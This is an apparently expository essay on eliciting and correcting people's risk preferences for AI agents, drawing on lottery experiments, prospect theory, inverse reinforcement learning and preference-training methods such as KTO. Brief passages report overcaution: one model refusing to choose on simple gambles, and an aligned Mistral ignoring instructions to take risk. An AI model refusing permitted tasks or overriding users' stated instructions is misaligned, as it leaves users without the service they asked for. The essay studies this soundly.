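Instructions that Claude wrote from the same 13 choices predicted almost as well as the choices themselves. Written instructions can evidently contain the information, and participants left some of it out. They wrote 239 characters on average, about two sentences, while Claude wrote 1,546. "Highest" and "chance" were five times as frequent in the participants' instructions as in Claude's, while "expected" and "value" were seven times as frequent in Claude's.

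Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggle to put their preferences into words, but some participants may not have made the effort. They had to stay on the screen for at least a minute, but the whole experiment took 27 minutes on average, and an extra sentence would rarely have changed anyone's bonus. Longer instructions also aren't always better. GPT-5.4 did no better with instructions it had written itself than with the participants' own, though its accuracy rose to 74% with Claude's.

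The participants with the most Allais-type switches gained most from showing their choices. Each person could make up to four such switches in the first 13 questions, and a quarter of participants made none. The fitted averages are:

| Allais-type switches | Accuracy from the instruction | Accuracy from the choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 78% |
| Four | 61% | 68% |

Someone who obeys expected utility theory only has to describe how much she values each sum of money. Someone who also gives extra weight to small probabilities has to describe that too, and may not know she does it. Careless answers could explain part of the decline, since someone who clicks at random will often switch and be hard to predict. But carelessness should reduce the accuracy of both predictions about equally, and the prediction based on the instructions lost more accuracy.

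### Do people know which agent understands them better?

Choices gave the more accurate prediction for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, while the two were equally accurate for the remaining 27% (figures are rounded). Among participants without a tie, 56% had picked the more accurate agent, which is not distinguishable from chance. Most had picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were inaccurate. Those who picked the instruction believed on average that it was the better guide, when in fact their choices were the better guide.

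Thirteen questions can hardly show which agent is better for a particular person, so what looks like a serious failure of self-knowledge may not be one. If the choice-based agent had the same three-point advantage for everybody, and the two agents disagreed on a quarter of the questions, chance variation would still leave it ahead for only about 47% of people, with the instruction-based agent ahead for 31% and the two tied for 22%. These figures are close to what Ellis and Huang observed.

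Even a participant who knew about the average advantage, and therefore picked the choices, would have had only a 62% chance of ending up with the winner (46 ÷ 74), not far above the 56%. People's expectations are stronger evidence, because they greatly overestimated the difference between the agents. A company shouldn't assume that a user who insists on writing her own instruction has good reason to.

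### What accuracy leaves out

Going from no information to 13 choices raised accuracy by nine percentage points. No method could have reached 100%, because Ellis and Huang took most of their hard questions from Agranov and Ortoleva, who had found that people often answer such questions differently when they see them several times in a row. Without a measure of how often people repeat their own answers, it's hard to judge how good 74% accuracy is.

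The comparison also favours choices over written statements, because Ellis and Huang made the second set of lotteries by slightly altering the first or multiplying the stakes by ten, so the earlier choices closely resembled those in the test. A participant who wrote "I don't mind losing a few dollars, but I'd never gamble with my rent" gave an agent useful information that no lottery in the experiment could have revealed.

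A more basic difficulty is that an agent can predict a person's choice correctly without serving that person. Suppose a participant asks for the lottery with the higher average payoff but, tired by the end of the session, picks the lower one by mistake. If agents are scored on whether they match her choice, one that reproduces her mistake scores higher than one that follows her instruction, even though the second did what she asked and would earn her more on average.

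This matters most for the Allais-type questions, where some people correct their choices once they see the conflict and others stand by them. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that it's unclear what an agent should aim for when stated and revealed preferences diverge, for example because a person says what sounds respectable. Their experiment shows that choices predict similar choices slightly better than stated preferences do. A different experiment would be needed to show which agent people are happier or better off with after they have seen the results.

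### Lotteries or self-reports?

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives advice that seems to conflict with these results. The report, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities with funding from OpenAI, reviews how developers could fit an AI agent to a user's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend against fitting a model to people's hypothetical choices among lotteries, because they consider people's actual past behaviour a more valid guide and general self-reports a more reliable one.

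They cite Holt and Laury's results with hypothetical stakes and the poor agreement between lottery methods of measuring risk preferences. They add that a traveller who leaves little time to catch a flight may be very careful with her pension. An agent that derives a precise risk coefficient from a person's answers will therefore fit the quirks of the questions it asked.

Their proposal starts instead with the rating from 0 to 10 that predicted everyday behaviour in the German survey. The developer sorts users into five classes and gives each class an agent with a matching profile. In their example, an AI travel agent gets someone who answers 0 or 1 to the airport six hours before an international flight, someone who answers 4 to 6 three hours before, and someone who answers 9 or 10 one hour before. The agent then adjusts based on the user's behaviour and her answers to simple questions, such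 as whether a layover was too long. It doesn't apply what it learns about flights to investments or health.

Clatterbuck and colleagues didn't test this scheme, and the hours are only illustrative. A developer would have to choose real ones, and would again face the problem of turning a rating into a policy. A business traveller who would lose a contract by missing a flight and a retired traveller who would lose an afternoon may both answer 5.

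The two pieces of work are compatible because they address different uses of lottery questions. Ellis and Huang used lottery choices with real money to predict more lottery choices. Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that choices in imaginary lotteries can predict any other kind of choice, and the near-zero correlations between different tasks in Basel and Berlin support that doubt. Clatterbuck and colleagues also rate direct observation highly when the recorded choices are of the same kind as the ones the agent will make. An investment agent that reads a client's past trades meets this condition, as do Ellis and Huang's 13 lotteries.

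Clatterbuck and colleagues favour written instructions partly because self-reports have a good record, but that record comes from rating scales. Ellis and Huang, by contrast, tested free-form instructions and found that they did worse than choices. They never gave an agent a self-rating, so nobody yet knows whether a rating from 0 to 10 would have done better or worse than two sentences of instructions.

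A travel agent's developer can draw on both. Clatterbuck and colleagues offer a pair of itineraries for this purpose:

- Long layover: 14 hours with probability 40%, 16 hours with probability 60%
- Short layover: 8 hours with probability 40%, 20 hours with probability 60%

Both take 15.2 hours on average, so a traveller who cares only about average time would be indifferent. A traveller's choice between them shows how much she minds the spread in travel times, and it is the kind of decision the agent will make for her. If the agent asks when she is about to book, the choice is also real rather than hypothetical. After two or three such questions, the agent could write out what it has inferred ("You prefer a longer trip to a 60% chance of a very late arrival") and let her correct it. Ellis and Huang's results suggest that such an AI-written summary would lose little of the information in the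 choices, but their participants had no chance to check the summaries.

### When agents bargain for people

In most delegation experiments the agents negotiate, so people's instructions have to cover how to deal with an opponent as well as which risks to take. Imas, Lee and Misra (2026), in *Agentic Interactions*, had people write instructions for AI agents that bought and sold on their behalf, and compared the agents' deals with those people negotiated themselves. The agents' results, if anything, varied more than the people's, even though the agents were built on the same model.

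Much of this variation depended on who had written the instruction. The writer's gender and personality helped to predict how well the agent did, even though the agent had no information about either. Some of these differences were the reverse of those in face-to-face bargaining. Imas and colleagues call the ability to make an agent pursue one's aims "machine fluency", and found that people differ in it considerably. If the same holds for instructions about risk, two equally cautious clients could end up with different portfolios because one writes better prompts.

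People may not notice when an agent serves them less well. Anthropic's *Project Deal* had Claude agents trade employees' belongings to test whether the agents could work out what people wanted. The trade publication Practical Ecommerce reports that the experiment involved 69 employees and real books, sporting goods and household products, and compared a stronger model with a weaker one. The choice of model affected the results, but users didn't notice that they had done worse. Someone whose agent takes slightly too much risk would find it even harder to tell, since a bad outcome may just be bad luck.

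*Choose Your Agent* (2026) criticises negotiation experiments of this kind for leaving out how much control the user keeps. If an agent suggests a deal and waits for approval, the user can reject a risk that her instruction did not mention, but she has to spend time reviewing the deal.

### Can a model take on a given person's attitude?

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) tested whether describing a character to Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, changes how much risk it takes. Agents chose among nine places to look for food, where the places with more food also carried a higher risk of attack by a predator. Risk-taking rose in order across eight descriptions, from very cautious to very bold. The model could therefore be more or less cautious on request, but an agent told to be "fairly cautious" may still take more or less risk than the user intended.

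The task is harder when the model has to infer a person's attitude to risk from other facts about them. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) gave two small models descriptions of 400 invented people. Llama-3-8B labelled 94.5% of the women and 24.5% of the men risk averse. The other model's labels were similarly lopsided.

Liu and colleagues regard these labels as reasonable because earlier research found that women were more cautious on average. But a difference in averages doesn't justify giving nearly every woman the same label. An investment service that relied on such a model would put a bold woman in a cautious portfolio because of her sex.

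When the same models priced lotteries while playing male and female characters, the difference between men and women nearly disappeared. Llama's estimated loss-aversion coefficient was 0.52 for the men and 0.49 for the women. The models had apparently learned a stereotype about who is cautious without connecting it to how people choose. Liu and colleagues propose further training to close this gap, but the training treats the models' own labels as the correct answers, so it would reinforce the stereotype.

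Real choices give a model better information about a person's risk preferences. Ellis and Huang cite a 2024 experiment by Jeongbin Kim and colleagues, in which GPT adapted its recommendations to a person's risk aversion when it received simulated choices. The participants in Ellis and Huang's own experiment made less consistent choices than simulated ones, but those choices still gave Claude enough information to do as well as the economists' formula.

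### The attitude a model brings with it

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) argues that a model's own attitude to risk fills the gaps that any instruction leaves. If many people use the same model, that attitude also affects how markets allocate resources. The paper warns that a model may reason well and still choose inconsistently, which would let a trader exploit its user, as with the preference reversals documented in the 1970s.

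In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) measured risk attitudes in 50 models with five methods, asking each question 100 times. The models' average self-ratings ranged from 0 to 8.1 out of 10. Their ranking by risk tolerance stayed fairly stable when the stakes rose to 10 or 100 times the original. Models with more risk-averse self-ratings also tended to make more risk-averse choices, whereas people's self-ratings hardly predict their behaviour in laboratory tasks.

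They then tested whether alignment training, which developers use to make models behave ethically, changes a model's attitude to risk. They trained five models on up to 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. In one test after the training, a model could bet any part of $10, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the bet. Each dollar bet gains 15.5 cents on average, so a risk-neutral agent would bet all $10.

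Mistral-7B, a small model with little earlier alignment training, bet $5.65 on average before the training and $1.05 after it. Ouyang and colleagues also told the model which attitude to adopt:

| Attitude requested | Original Mistral | Trained on harmlessness only | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk loving | $8.16 | $9.00 | $0 |
| Risk neutral | $7.16 | $4.39 | $0 |
| Risk averse | $1.78 | $0.10 | $0 |

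In the last column, the instruction has no effect. Ouyang and colleagues take this as evidence that alignment makes models cautious in a way that users can't easily override. The middle column doesn't fit that claim, because the model trained only on harmlessness followed the instructions more closely than the original did. Heavy training on a few examples may also have damaged a small model in other ways, as its score on a test of judging sentiment fell from 70% to 17%.

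Across the five models, a 10% rise in ethical answers was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in risk-taking. That estimate depends heavily on Mistral's results. GPT-4o, which already gave the ethical answer more than 90% of the time, hardly changed. The experiment shows that ethical training can make a model more cautious even when nobody intended it, but it gives little indication of how large the effect is in current models.

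### Current models

More recent models are mostly closer to risk neutrality. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), five of nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, took a gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. The models' loss aversion coefficients ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, well below Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25 for people.

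Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, followed the change across generations of OpenAI's models. They offered each model a 50% chance of 20 tokens or a sure amount between 5 and 15. GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth 7.57 tokens and GPT-5.1 as worth 9.29. GPT-5.6 reached 9.49, which on their scale counts as fully risk neutral. (The figure is probably below 10 because a model that takes the sure amount in a tie switches between 9 and 10.)

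The researchers believe newer models are more consistent because these models calculate expected values. GPT-5.6 Sol did this almost regardless of what was at stake, even when a scenario included legal constraints. That makes it predictable, but many people would not want an agent like this to handle their savings without further instructions.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and responded more to the type of decision. Its successor, Opus 5.5, was more cautious still and often refused to choose. Opus 5 was also the least stable of four leading models. The value it put on the gamble shifted by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or one at a time, a change that had no effect on the other three. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but its figures measure variation, so they show the opposite.)

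The newest GPT models are the closest to risk neutral, which wouldn't be expected if alignment training always made models cautious, as Ouyang and colleagues' results might suggest. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that the trend isn't an inevitable result of making models larger, but they don't identify which part of the training produces caution or risk neutrality. Their gambles all had even odds, so the results can't show whether a model overweights small probabilities. They also warn that answers to lottery questions may not predict how a model behaves when it carries out a real task.

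The way a model learns the odds can also matter. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted prospect theory to models that either received the probabilities or had to infer them from a sample of outcomes. Claude Haiku's coefficient of loss aversion fell from 3.89 with stated probabilities to 0.90 with samples, while GPT-4.1's rose from 0.01 to 3.42. Changes this large suggest that the coefficient doesn't describe anything stable in these two models. But GPT-5.1's choices fitted the theory almost perfectly in both conditions.

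Ouyang and colleagues point out that a company may tune its service to one model's risk attitude, and an update may then change that attitude. A client's portfolio could become more or less risky even though her instruction, finances and wishes have not changed. Before each update, the company could run its clients' existing instructions through the old and new models on the same decisions. Where the models choose differently, the instruction is not specific enough, and the company can ask the client what she wants in those cases.

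## Formal methods for learning and correcting risk preferences

An AI agent that compares a safe option with a risky one needs a numerical value for each outcome. People rarely supply these values, so a developer has to calculate them from what people say, what they do or how they rate the agent's work. Each calculation relies on an assumption about how people arrive at these responses, and if the assumption is wrong, the agent may take risks that its user would have refused.

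### Correcting an answer with prospect theory

Suppose a traveller can take either a slow train that is certain to arrive in the evening or a faster route with a tight connection. On the faster route, she arrives at noon if she makes the connection and the next morning if she misses it. Her agent asks at what probability of making the connection she would find the two routes equally good, and she answers 90%.

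We can set the utility of arriving at noon to 1 and of arriving the next morning to 0. If she obeys expected utility theory, the evening arrival has a utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90, and the agent should choose the fast route only when her chance of making the connection is above 90%. Decision analysts call this form of questioning the probability equivalence method. Health economists use it to value illnesses, with full health as the best outcome and death as the worst.

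Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, argue that utilities calculated in this way are biased. On their account, the traveller treats the certain evening arrival as her reference point. If its utility is u, arriving at noon is a gain of 1 − u and arriving the next morning is a loss of u. If she follows prospect theory, she is indifferent when the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

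w⁺(p)·(1 − u) = λ·w⁻(1 − p)·u

Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting functions for gains and losses, λ is the coefficient of loss aversion and p is her answer. Solving for u gives

u = w⁺(p) ÷ (w⁺(p) + λ·w⁻(1 − p))

With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters, w⁺(0.90) is 0.712, w⁻(0.10) is 0.170 and λ is 2.25. The utility of the evening arrival is then 0.712 ÷ (0.712 + 0.383), or about 0.65. Loss aversion alone would lower it from 0.90 to 0.80, and probability weighting lowers it further to 0.65.

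The agent then uses 0.65 in an ordinary expected utility calculation. Prospect theory explains the traveller's answer, but expected utility theory decides what the agent does:

| Chance of making the connection | Route if u = 0.90 | Route if u = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Fast | Fast |
| 80% | Slow | Fast |
| 60% | Slow | Slow |

In the middle row, the corrected agent exposes her to a 20% chance of arriving the next morning, twice the risk she said she would accept.

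### Tests of the correction

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker's evidence comes from comparing two ways of asking the question. An analyst can specify a guaranteed outcome and ask what probability makes the gamble equally good, or specify the probability and ask which guaranteed outcome is as good as the gamble. Under expected utility theory, the two methods must agree. Sugden (2022) explains in *Debiasing or regularisation?* that, in practice, someone who goes from a health state to a probability and back again usually ends up with a better health state than the one she started from. The correction removed this discrepancy in Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker's experiment.

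A harder test followed. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, had 65 economics students in Murcia value two health states with five methods, in sessions at least a week apart. Five methods allow ten comparisons between pairs of methods. The researchers made these comparisons for each health state and for three lengths of life:

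| How the researchers calculated the utilities | Significant differences, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility theory | 6 to 9 |
| Prospect theory with the 1992 parameters | 4 to 7 |
| Prospect theory with parameters fitted to these students | 1 to 4 |

The bottom row makes prospect theory look better than it should, because the researchers chose the parameters for that row to make the five methods agree as closely as possible. The middle row shows what a company would get using the parameters from the 1992 article.

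The median answers show how the standard correction can go wrong. The students would give up 24 years in the milder health state for a gamble between full health and death only if the chance of full health was at least 68%. In a second question, they judged a 35% chance of those 24 years to be as good as a 17% chance of 24 years in full health, with death as the alternative in both gambles. Under expected utility theory, these answers imply utilities of 0.68 and 0.49 (0.17 ÷ 0.35) for the same health state. Applying the 1992 parameters to the same medians, with death as the reference point in the second question, gives 0.40 and 0.70, which is a wider gap in the opposite direction.

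Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest that their students overweighted small probabilities less than people usually do. Other researchers doubt prospect theory itself. In *Uncertainty Equivalents*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2010) found that expected utility theory performed well when outcomes were not close to certain but failed near certainty for about 40% of participants. They also strongly rejected prospect theory's probability weighting. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, Harrison and Swarthout conclude that the theory needs to explain laboratory data much better than it does in their analysis.

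These results suggest changing the question before correcting the answer. In Murcia, the two methods that compared one gamble with another gave similar utilities under expected utility theory, if one assumes that every year of life counts equally. The trade-off method goes further by making the probability weights cancel out. Suppose an investment service asks a client what prize x would make these two options equally good:

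- a 50% chance of x, and £100 otherwise
- a 50% chance of £1,000, and £200 otherwise

She says £1,300. The service then replaces the £1,000 with £1,300 and asks again, and she says £1,700. Both times, the larger prize has to make up for the same drop from £200 to £100, with the same weights. Going from £1,000 to £1,300 must therefore be worth as much to her as going from £1,300 to £1,700, however she weights a 50% chance. However, this method takes more questions, and more complicated ones. *Equal Tails* proposes the simpler change of giving all the lotteries in a comparison the same range of outcomes.

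### Average parameters and assumed reference points

If the traveller's agent keeps the original question, it needs her own parameters, because the 1992 medians may not fit her. Pedroni and colleagues found a median loss aversion coefficient of 1.36 in one set of lotteries. With that coefficient, her 90% becomes a utility of 0.75 instead of 0.65. An agent using 0.65 would take a connection with a 70% chance of success, but one using 0.75 would not.

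Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, measured the parameters separately for each of 99 students in Rotterdam. They compared probability equivalents with a method that involves no risk, in which people say how many years in full health are as good as 20 years in a worse state. The two methods gave significantly different values for all three health states before the correction and for none of them afterwards. But each session took about 55 minutes, which is long for a routine task such as booking a train.

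Agreement between methods also doesn't prove that the corrected number is right, because two methods can share an error. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker concede that there is no gold standard for utility. A correction removes only the biases included in its model. *Correcting Biases in Standard Gamble and Time Tradeoff Utilities* (van Osch, Wakker and colleagues, 2004) lists another bias, scale compatibility, which is the tendency to pay most attention to the quantity used to state the answer. The traveller answers in probabilities, so she may focus on the 90% chance of success or on the 10% chance of failure, and these would push her answer in opposite directions.

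The reference point is an assumption too. Lipman and colleagues point out that the formula is valid only if the person compares everything with the certain outcome. If the traveller instead thinks of the next morning as her starting point, every outcome is a gain or no change. If she has set her heart on noon, every outcome is a loss or no change. The same answer of 90% then gives three different utilities:

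| Her reference point | Formula for u | Utility of the evening arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Evening (certain) | w⁺(p) ÷ (w⁺(p) + λ·w⁻(1 − p)) | 0.65 |
| Next morning (worst) | w⁺(p) | 0.71 |
| Noon (best) | 1 − w⁻(1 − p) | 0.83 |

The agent can't tell from her answer which row applies. If her chance of making the connection is 75%, the fast route is better under two of the rows and the slow route is better under the other.

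Even with perfect parameters, the correction looks paternalistic, since the agent replaces the traveller's answer with one it considers better. Sugden objects to the idea that a true preference underlies the biased one. Expected utility theory requires a person's preferences to be consistent, but it doesn't determine which of two conflicting answers she should change. Someone may prefer the certain outcome when she thinks of it as already hers and the gamble when she doesn't, and have no further preference for an analyst to uncover.

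Sugden nevertheless defends Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker's method for its intended purpose. A public health service has to divide a budget among patients and justify its decisions consistently, so it can adjust survey answers to fit a consistent model without claiming that the respondents were mistaken. A travel agent that acts for one person on her own trip has no such reason to adjust her answers. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker also preferred to have an interviewer help the client reconsider inconsistent choices, and offered the formula for cases where that was impractical. An AI agent can easily hold that conversation. It can tell the traveller that at 80% she would arrive the next morning on one such trip in five, and ask whether she still wants the slow train.

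### Inferring an objective from behaviour

Developers can try to infer people's risk preferences from their behaviour instead of asking about them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the objective function and the system learns a policy. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system instead observes a person's policy and searches for an objective function that would explain it. Knowing the objective is more useful than copying the behaviour if the system has to work in new situations or do better than the person it learned from.

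Most methods allow for some mistakes. A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often, but not always. In symbols, the probability of choosing option a is

P(a) = exp(β·V(a)) ÷ the sum of exp(β·V(b)) over all options b

where V is the value of an option and a higher β means fewer mistakes. If V is an average, this model treats people as risk neutral apart from random slips.

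Suppose the delivery robot's customer always chooses the back streets, which take 30 minutes for certain. The main road averages 28 minutes, but it takes 20 when the bridge is down and 100 when it is up. A learner that assumes she is risk-neutral has to conclude that she likes something else about the back streets, worth at least two minutes to her. If the city replaces the bridge and the main road then takes 28 minutes every time, the robot will still use the back streets, even though she no longer has a reason to prefer them.

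A risk-sensitive learner also infers how she treats risk. Suppose she judges each route by the average time of its slowest trips, where s is the share of trips she counts. For the main road, this average is 20 + 8 ÷ s minutes, as long as s is at least 10%. Her choice of the back streets shows that s is below 80%. If she switches to the main road when roadworks lengthen the back streets to 40 minutes, s must be between 40% and 80%, and further choices narrow this range.

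Majumdar and Pavone, who recommended measures of this kind for robots, developed a general version with Sumeet Singh and Jonathan Lacotte in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2018). Their method can infer attitudes to risk that range from judging options by their average outcome to judging them by their worst case. It can also infer, at the same time, how bad the person considers each outcome. They tested it with ten people in a driving simulator, who had to follow an erratic lead car as closely as they could without hitting it. Their driving styles ranged from highly risk averse to risk neutral. The method predicted their driving more accurately than a risk-neutral model did, especially when a collision was possible.

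An experiment with ten people playing a game can show that the method works, but not that people would want a car to take the same risks when they are passengers. Basu's participants did not want their car to do so.

A less controversial use for a model of someone's risk attitude is to predict what she will do next. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Bıyık and colleagues, 2020) gave robots a model of people based on cumulative prospect theory. In one study, people had to decide whether to stop or speed up as a traffic light was about to change. In another, they stacked cups with a robot arm and could build either an efficient tower that might fall or a more stable one that took longer. The model predicted people's choices better than a model of noisy rationality did, and working with the robot became safer and more efficient.

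A robot trying to avoid a collision should expect people to overweight small probabilities if they do, whether or not this is a mistake. A robot that chooses for a person has to decide whether to do the same. Kwon and colleagues' results support using prospect theory to predict what people will do, but they don't show whether a robot should follow it when choosing for them.

Limits on money or time can also make an agent behave as if it had an attitude to risk. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that have to stop when they run out of resources. Suppose a trading agent has a budget of £100 and is offered a bet with an equal chance of winning £130 or losing £100. The bet gains £15 on average. But if the agent loses, it has to stop trading and misses £50 of later earnings. That is an average loss of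 £25, so it refuses the bet. Its owner, who could easily top up the budget, would have wanted it to accept.

The agent here is risk neutral about money, but an observer who didn't know about the budget would call it cautious. A learner can make the same mistake about people. A client who turns down good bets because a loss would leave her unable to pay the rent may look risk averse even if she has no special dislike of risk.

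### Why behaviour can't separate wants from errors

More data would help with the budget, because the client would behave differently once she had savings. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a problem that no amount of behavioural data can solve. They model a person as a reward function, which says how good each action is for her, and a planner, which turns that reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her reasoning, good and bad. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts from it.

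Suppose the traveller always takes the slow train. Each of these explanations fits perfectly:

| What she wants | Reward: slow train | Reward: fast route | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slow train | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher reward |
| The fast route | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower reward |
| Neither in particular | 0 | 0 | Takes the slow train whatever the rewards are |

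Watching her for another ten years wouldn't help, because all three rows predict the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the general version. Even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, every reward function has some planner that turns it into exactly that behaviour.

Without an assumption about her planner, an agent acting on her behalf can't be guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1. If the agent always books the slow train and she really wanted the fast route, she could lose 2 points each time, the largest possible loss. Tossing a coin would reduce the worst possible average loss to 1 point, and no policy can guarantee less.

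Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The programs for the rows in the table need little more than a record of her behaviour and one instruction. Changing the sign of both her rewards and her planner also adds almost nothing to the program, so the explanation in which she wants the opposite is about as simple as the one in which she wants what she seems to want.

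A realistic account of a person would have to specify each of her biases and how strong it is in every situation, so it would probably be longer than the absurd accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it would be longer but don't prove it. The result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since for any explanation, someone could invent a language in which it is short.

The same ambiguity matters in practice even if we rule out the implausible case in which the traveller always does the opposite of what she wants. Her answer of 90% fits either a utility of 0.90 with no bias or a utility of 0.65 with the 1992 biases. Further questions could show that she gives losses extra weight, but not whether that weight belongs in her reward function, as something she cares about, or in her planner, as a mistake. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker assume it belongs in the planner.

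### Assumptions that help

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as good reasoning and observation can't establish them. People evidently share some, or they could never agree that a friend had made a mistake. A developer can choose among several:

- People choose better options more often than worse ones. Noisy rationality rules out the second and third rows of the table, but misreads any error that people make regularly.
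- People have particular biases of a known form. Owain Evans and colleagues inferred preferences together with biases such as giving too much weight to the near future. This works only if the list of biases is right.
- People make the same errors in tasks where the observer knows what they want. The learner can then study the planner there and apply it elsewhere.
- People can recognise some of their own mistakes. The agent can then treat a correction as better evidence than the original choice.

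Oprea's mirrors suit the third assumption well because they carry no risk, so any wrong value a client gives must be an error. An investment service could then allow for a similar error when the client values the matching lottery. But this would help only if people made the same error in both tasks, which is part of what Oprea and his critics dispute.

The last assumption is the most natural for an AI agent, which can ask her for an explanation. But that explanation is also behaviour, so the agent has to assume that it is sincere and well considered. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgements of their own values can shift with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

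### Learning from ratings

Developers of language models mostly learn from ratings. In the usual procedure, a rater compares two responses to the same request and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry formula turns many such comparisons into scores. If response A has score r(A) and response B has score r(B), then

P(rater picks A) = exp(r(A)) ÷ (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. The developer finds the scores that best fit the raters' choices, then trains the model to produce responses with a high average score. (Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, trains the model on the pairs without calculating separate scores first.)

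The formula is the same as noisy rationality with two options. It assumes that each response has a single score shared by all raters, and that their choices depend only on the difference between the two scores, plus random error. If 60% of raters like a bold investment plan and 40% like a cautious one, the bold plan scores about 0.4 points higher. A model that always gives the higher-scoring response will recommend the bold plan to everyone.

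For decisions under risk, the units of the scores are a bigger problem. A utility has to measure how much risk someone would accept to get one outcome instead of another, but a Bradley-Terry score measures how consistently people pick one option over another. Suppose 99% of raters prefer arriving at noon to arriving in the evening, and 99% prefer the evening to the next morning. Both gaps are then 4.6 points, which puts the evening halfway between the other two, even though the raters never said how much worse the next morning is. An agent that treated these scores as utilities would accept any connection with a better than 50% chance of being made, although the traveller asked for 90%.

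### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization sounds like the obvious remedy. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced it in *KTO* (2024) as a way to train language models on single responses that someone has marked as desirable or undesirable, so developers don't need pairs. For each response, the method calculates how much more likely the new model is to produce it than the original model was. The logarithm of that ratio is r, and z₀ is a reference point based on how far the new model has moved from the original overall. Training then minimises the average of

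λ_D·(1 − σ(β·(r − z₀))) for desirable responses, and λ_U·σ(β·(r − z₀)) for undesirable ones

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Making a desirable response more likely lowers the loss, as does making an undesirable one less likely.

The formula uses three ideas from prospect theory. It measures gains and losses from a reference point. Its curve flattens in both directions. When β is 1, moving from 0 to 1 above the reference point raises σ by 0.23, while moving from 4 to 5 raises it by only 0.01. It also has separate weights for desirable and undesirable responses, which allow for something like loss aversion. The formula doesn't include probability weighting.

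None of these quantities describes a person's attitude to risk. The "gains" are changes in how likely a model is to write a particular text, and the raters never face a gamble. Developers choose λ_D and λ_U to make training work. *SLIME* (2026), a paper on a newer training method, describes them as settings that help when one kind of response is much rarer than the other. A developer with 1,000 desirable responses and 4,000 undesirable ones might set λ_D to 4 and λ_U to 1 to give both groups equal influence. If those numbers measured loss aversion, they would mean that people care four times as much about gains as about losses.

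Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the method matched or beat training on pairs, and suggest that objectives like theirs succeed partly because they reflect human biases. A more ordinary explanation is that the flat ends of the curve keep the model from fitting mislabelled responses. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which applies the method to image generators, also mentions that it is resilient to noisy data. Good results on language and image tasks can't show which explanation is right.

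Later work has kept the borrowed ideas but moved further from people's actual choices under risk. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on the method to make reasoning models more factual, citing its ability to handle unequal numbers of chosen and rejected responses. In *Humanline* (2025), Ethayarajh and colleagues add probability weighting. They argue that a standard technique for stabilizing training, which limits how far a single update can move the model, happens to resemble the way people misperceive probabilities. The weighting applies to the probabilities of the model's outputs, so a model trained this way won't necessarily overweight a 1% chance of losing its user's savings.

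For ratings to show an attitude to risk, the developer must ask raters to compare options that differ in risk. Raters could choose between a plan that is certain to arrive in the evening and one with an 80% chance of arriving at noon and a 20% chance of arriving the next morning. With enough such pairs at different odds, the scores would have to reflect how much risk the raters accept. These comparisons would be lottery experiments, and the developer would still have to decide which of the raters' answers to correct.

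## Arguments about whose attitude to risk a system should follow

Even if a carmaker could perfectly measure every customer's attitude to risk, it would still have to decide whether its cars should copy those attitudes. One company sets the policy for thousands of cars, and the cars endanger people who never bought one. Thoma argues that the right attitude to risk depends on whose decisions a system is making. A self-driving car might act for its owner or the driver it replaces, whom she calls low-level agents, or for the designers and regulators who control many cars at once, whom she calls high-level agents. She calls the difficulty of choosing between them the moral proxy problem.

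### One choice or a hundred thousand

Thoma makes her argument with two cases. In one, the automated rescue centre can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. In the other, a self-driving car approaches someone stumbling at the side of the road. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance that a car coming from behind will crash into it, killing the two people in the other car. The self-driving car's passenger is safe either way.

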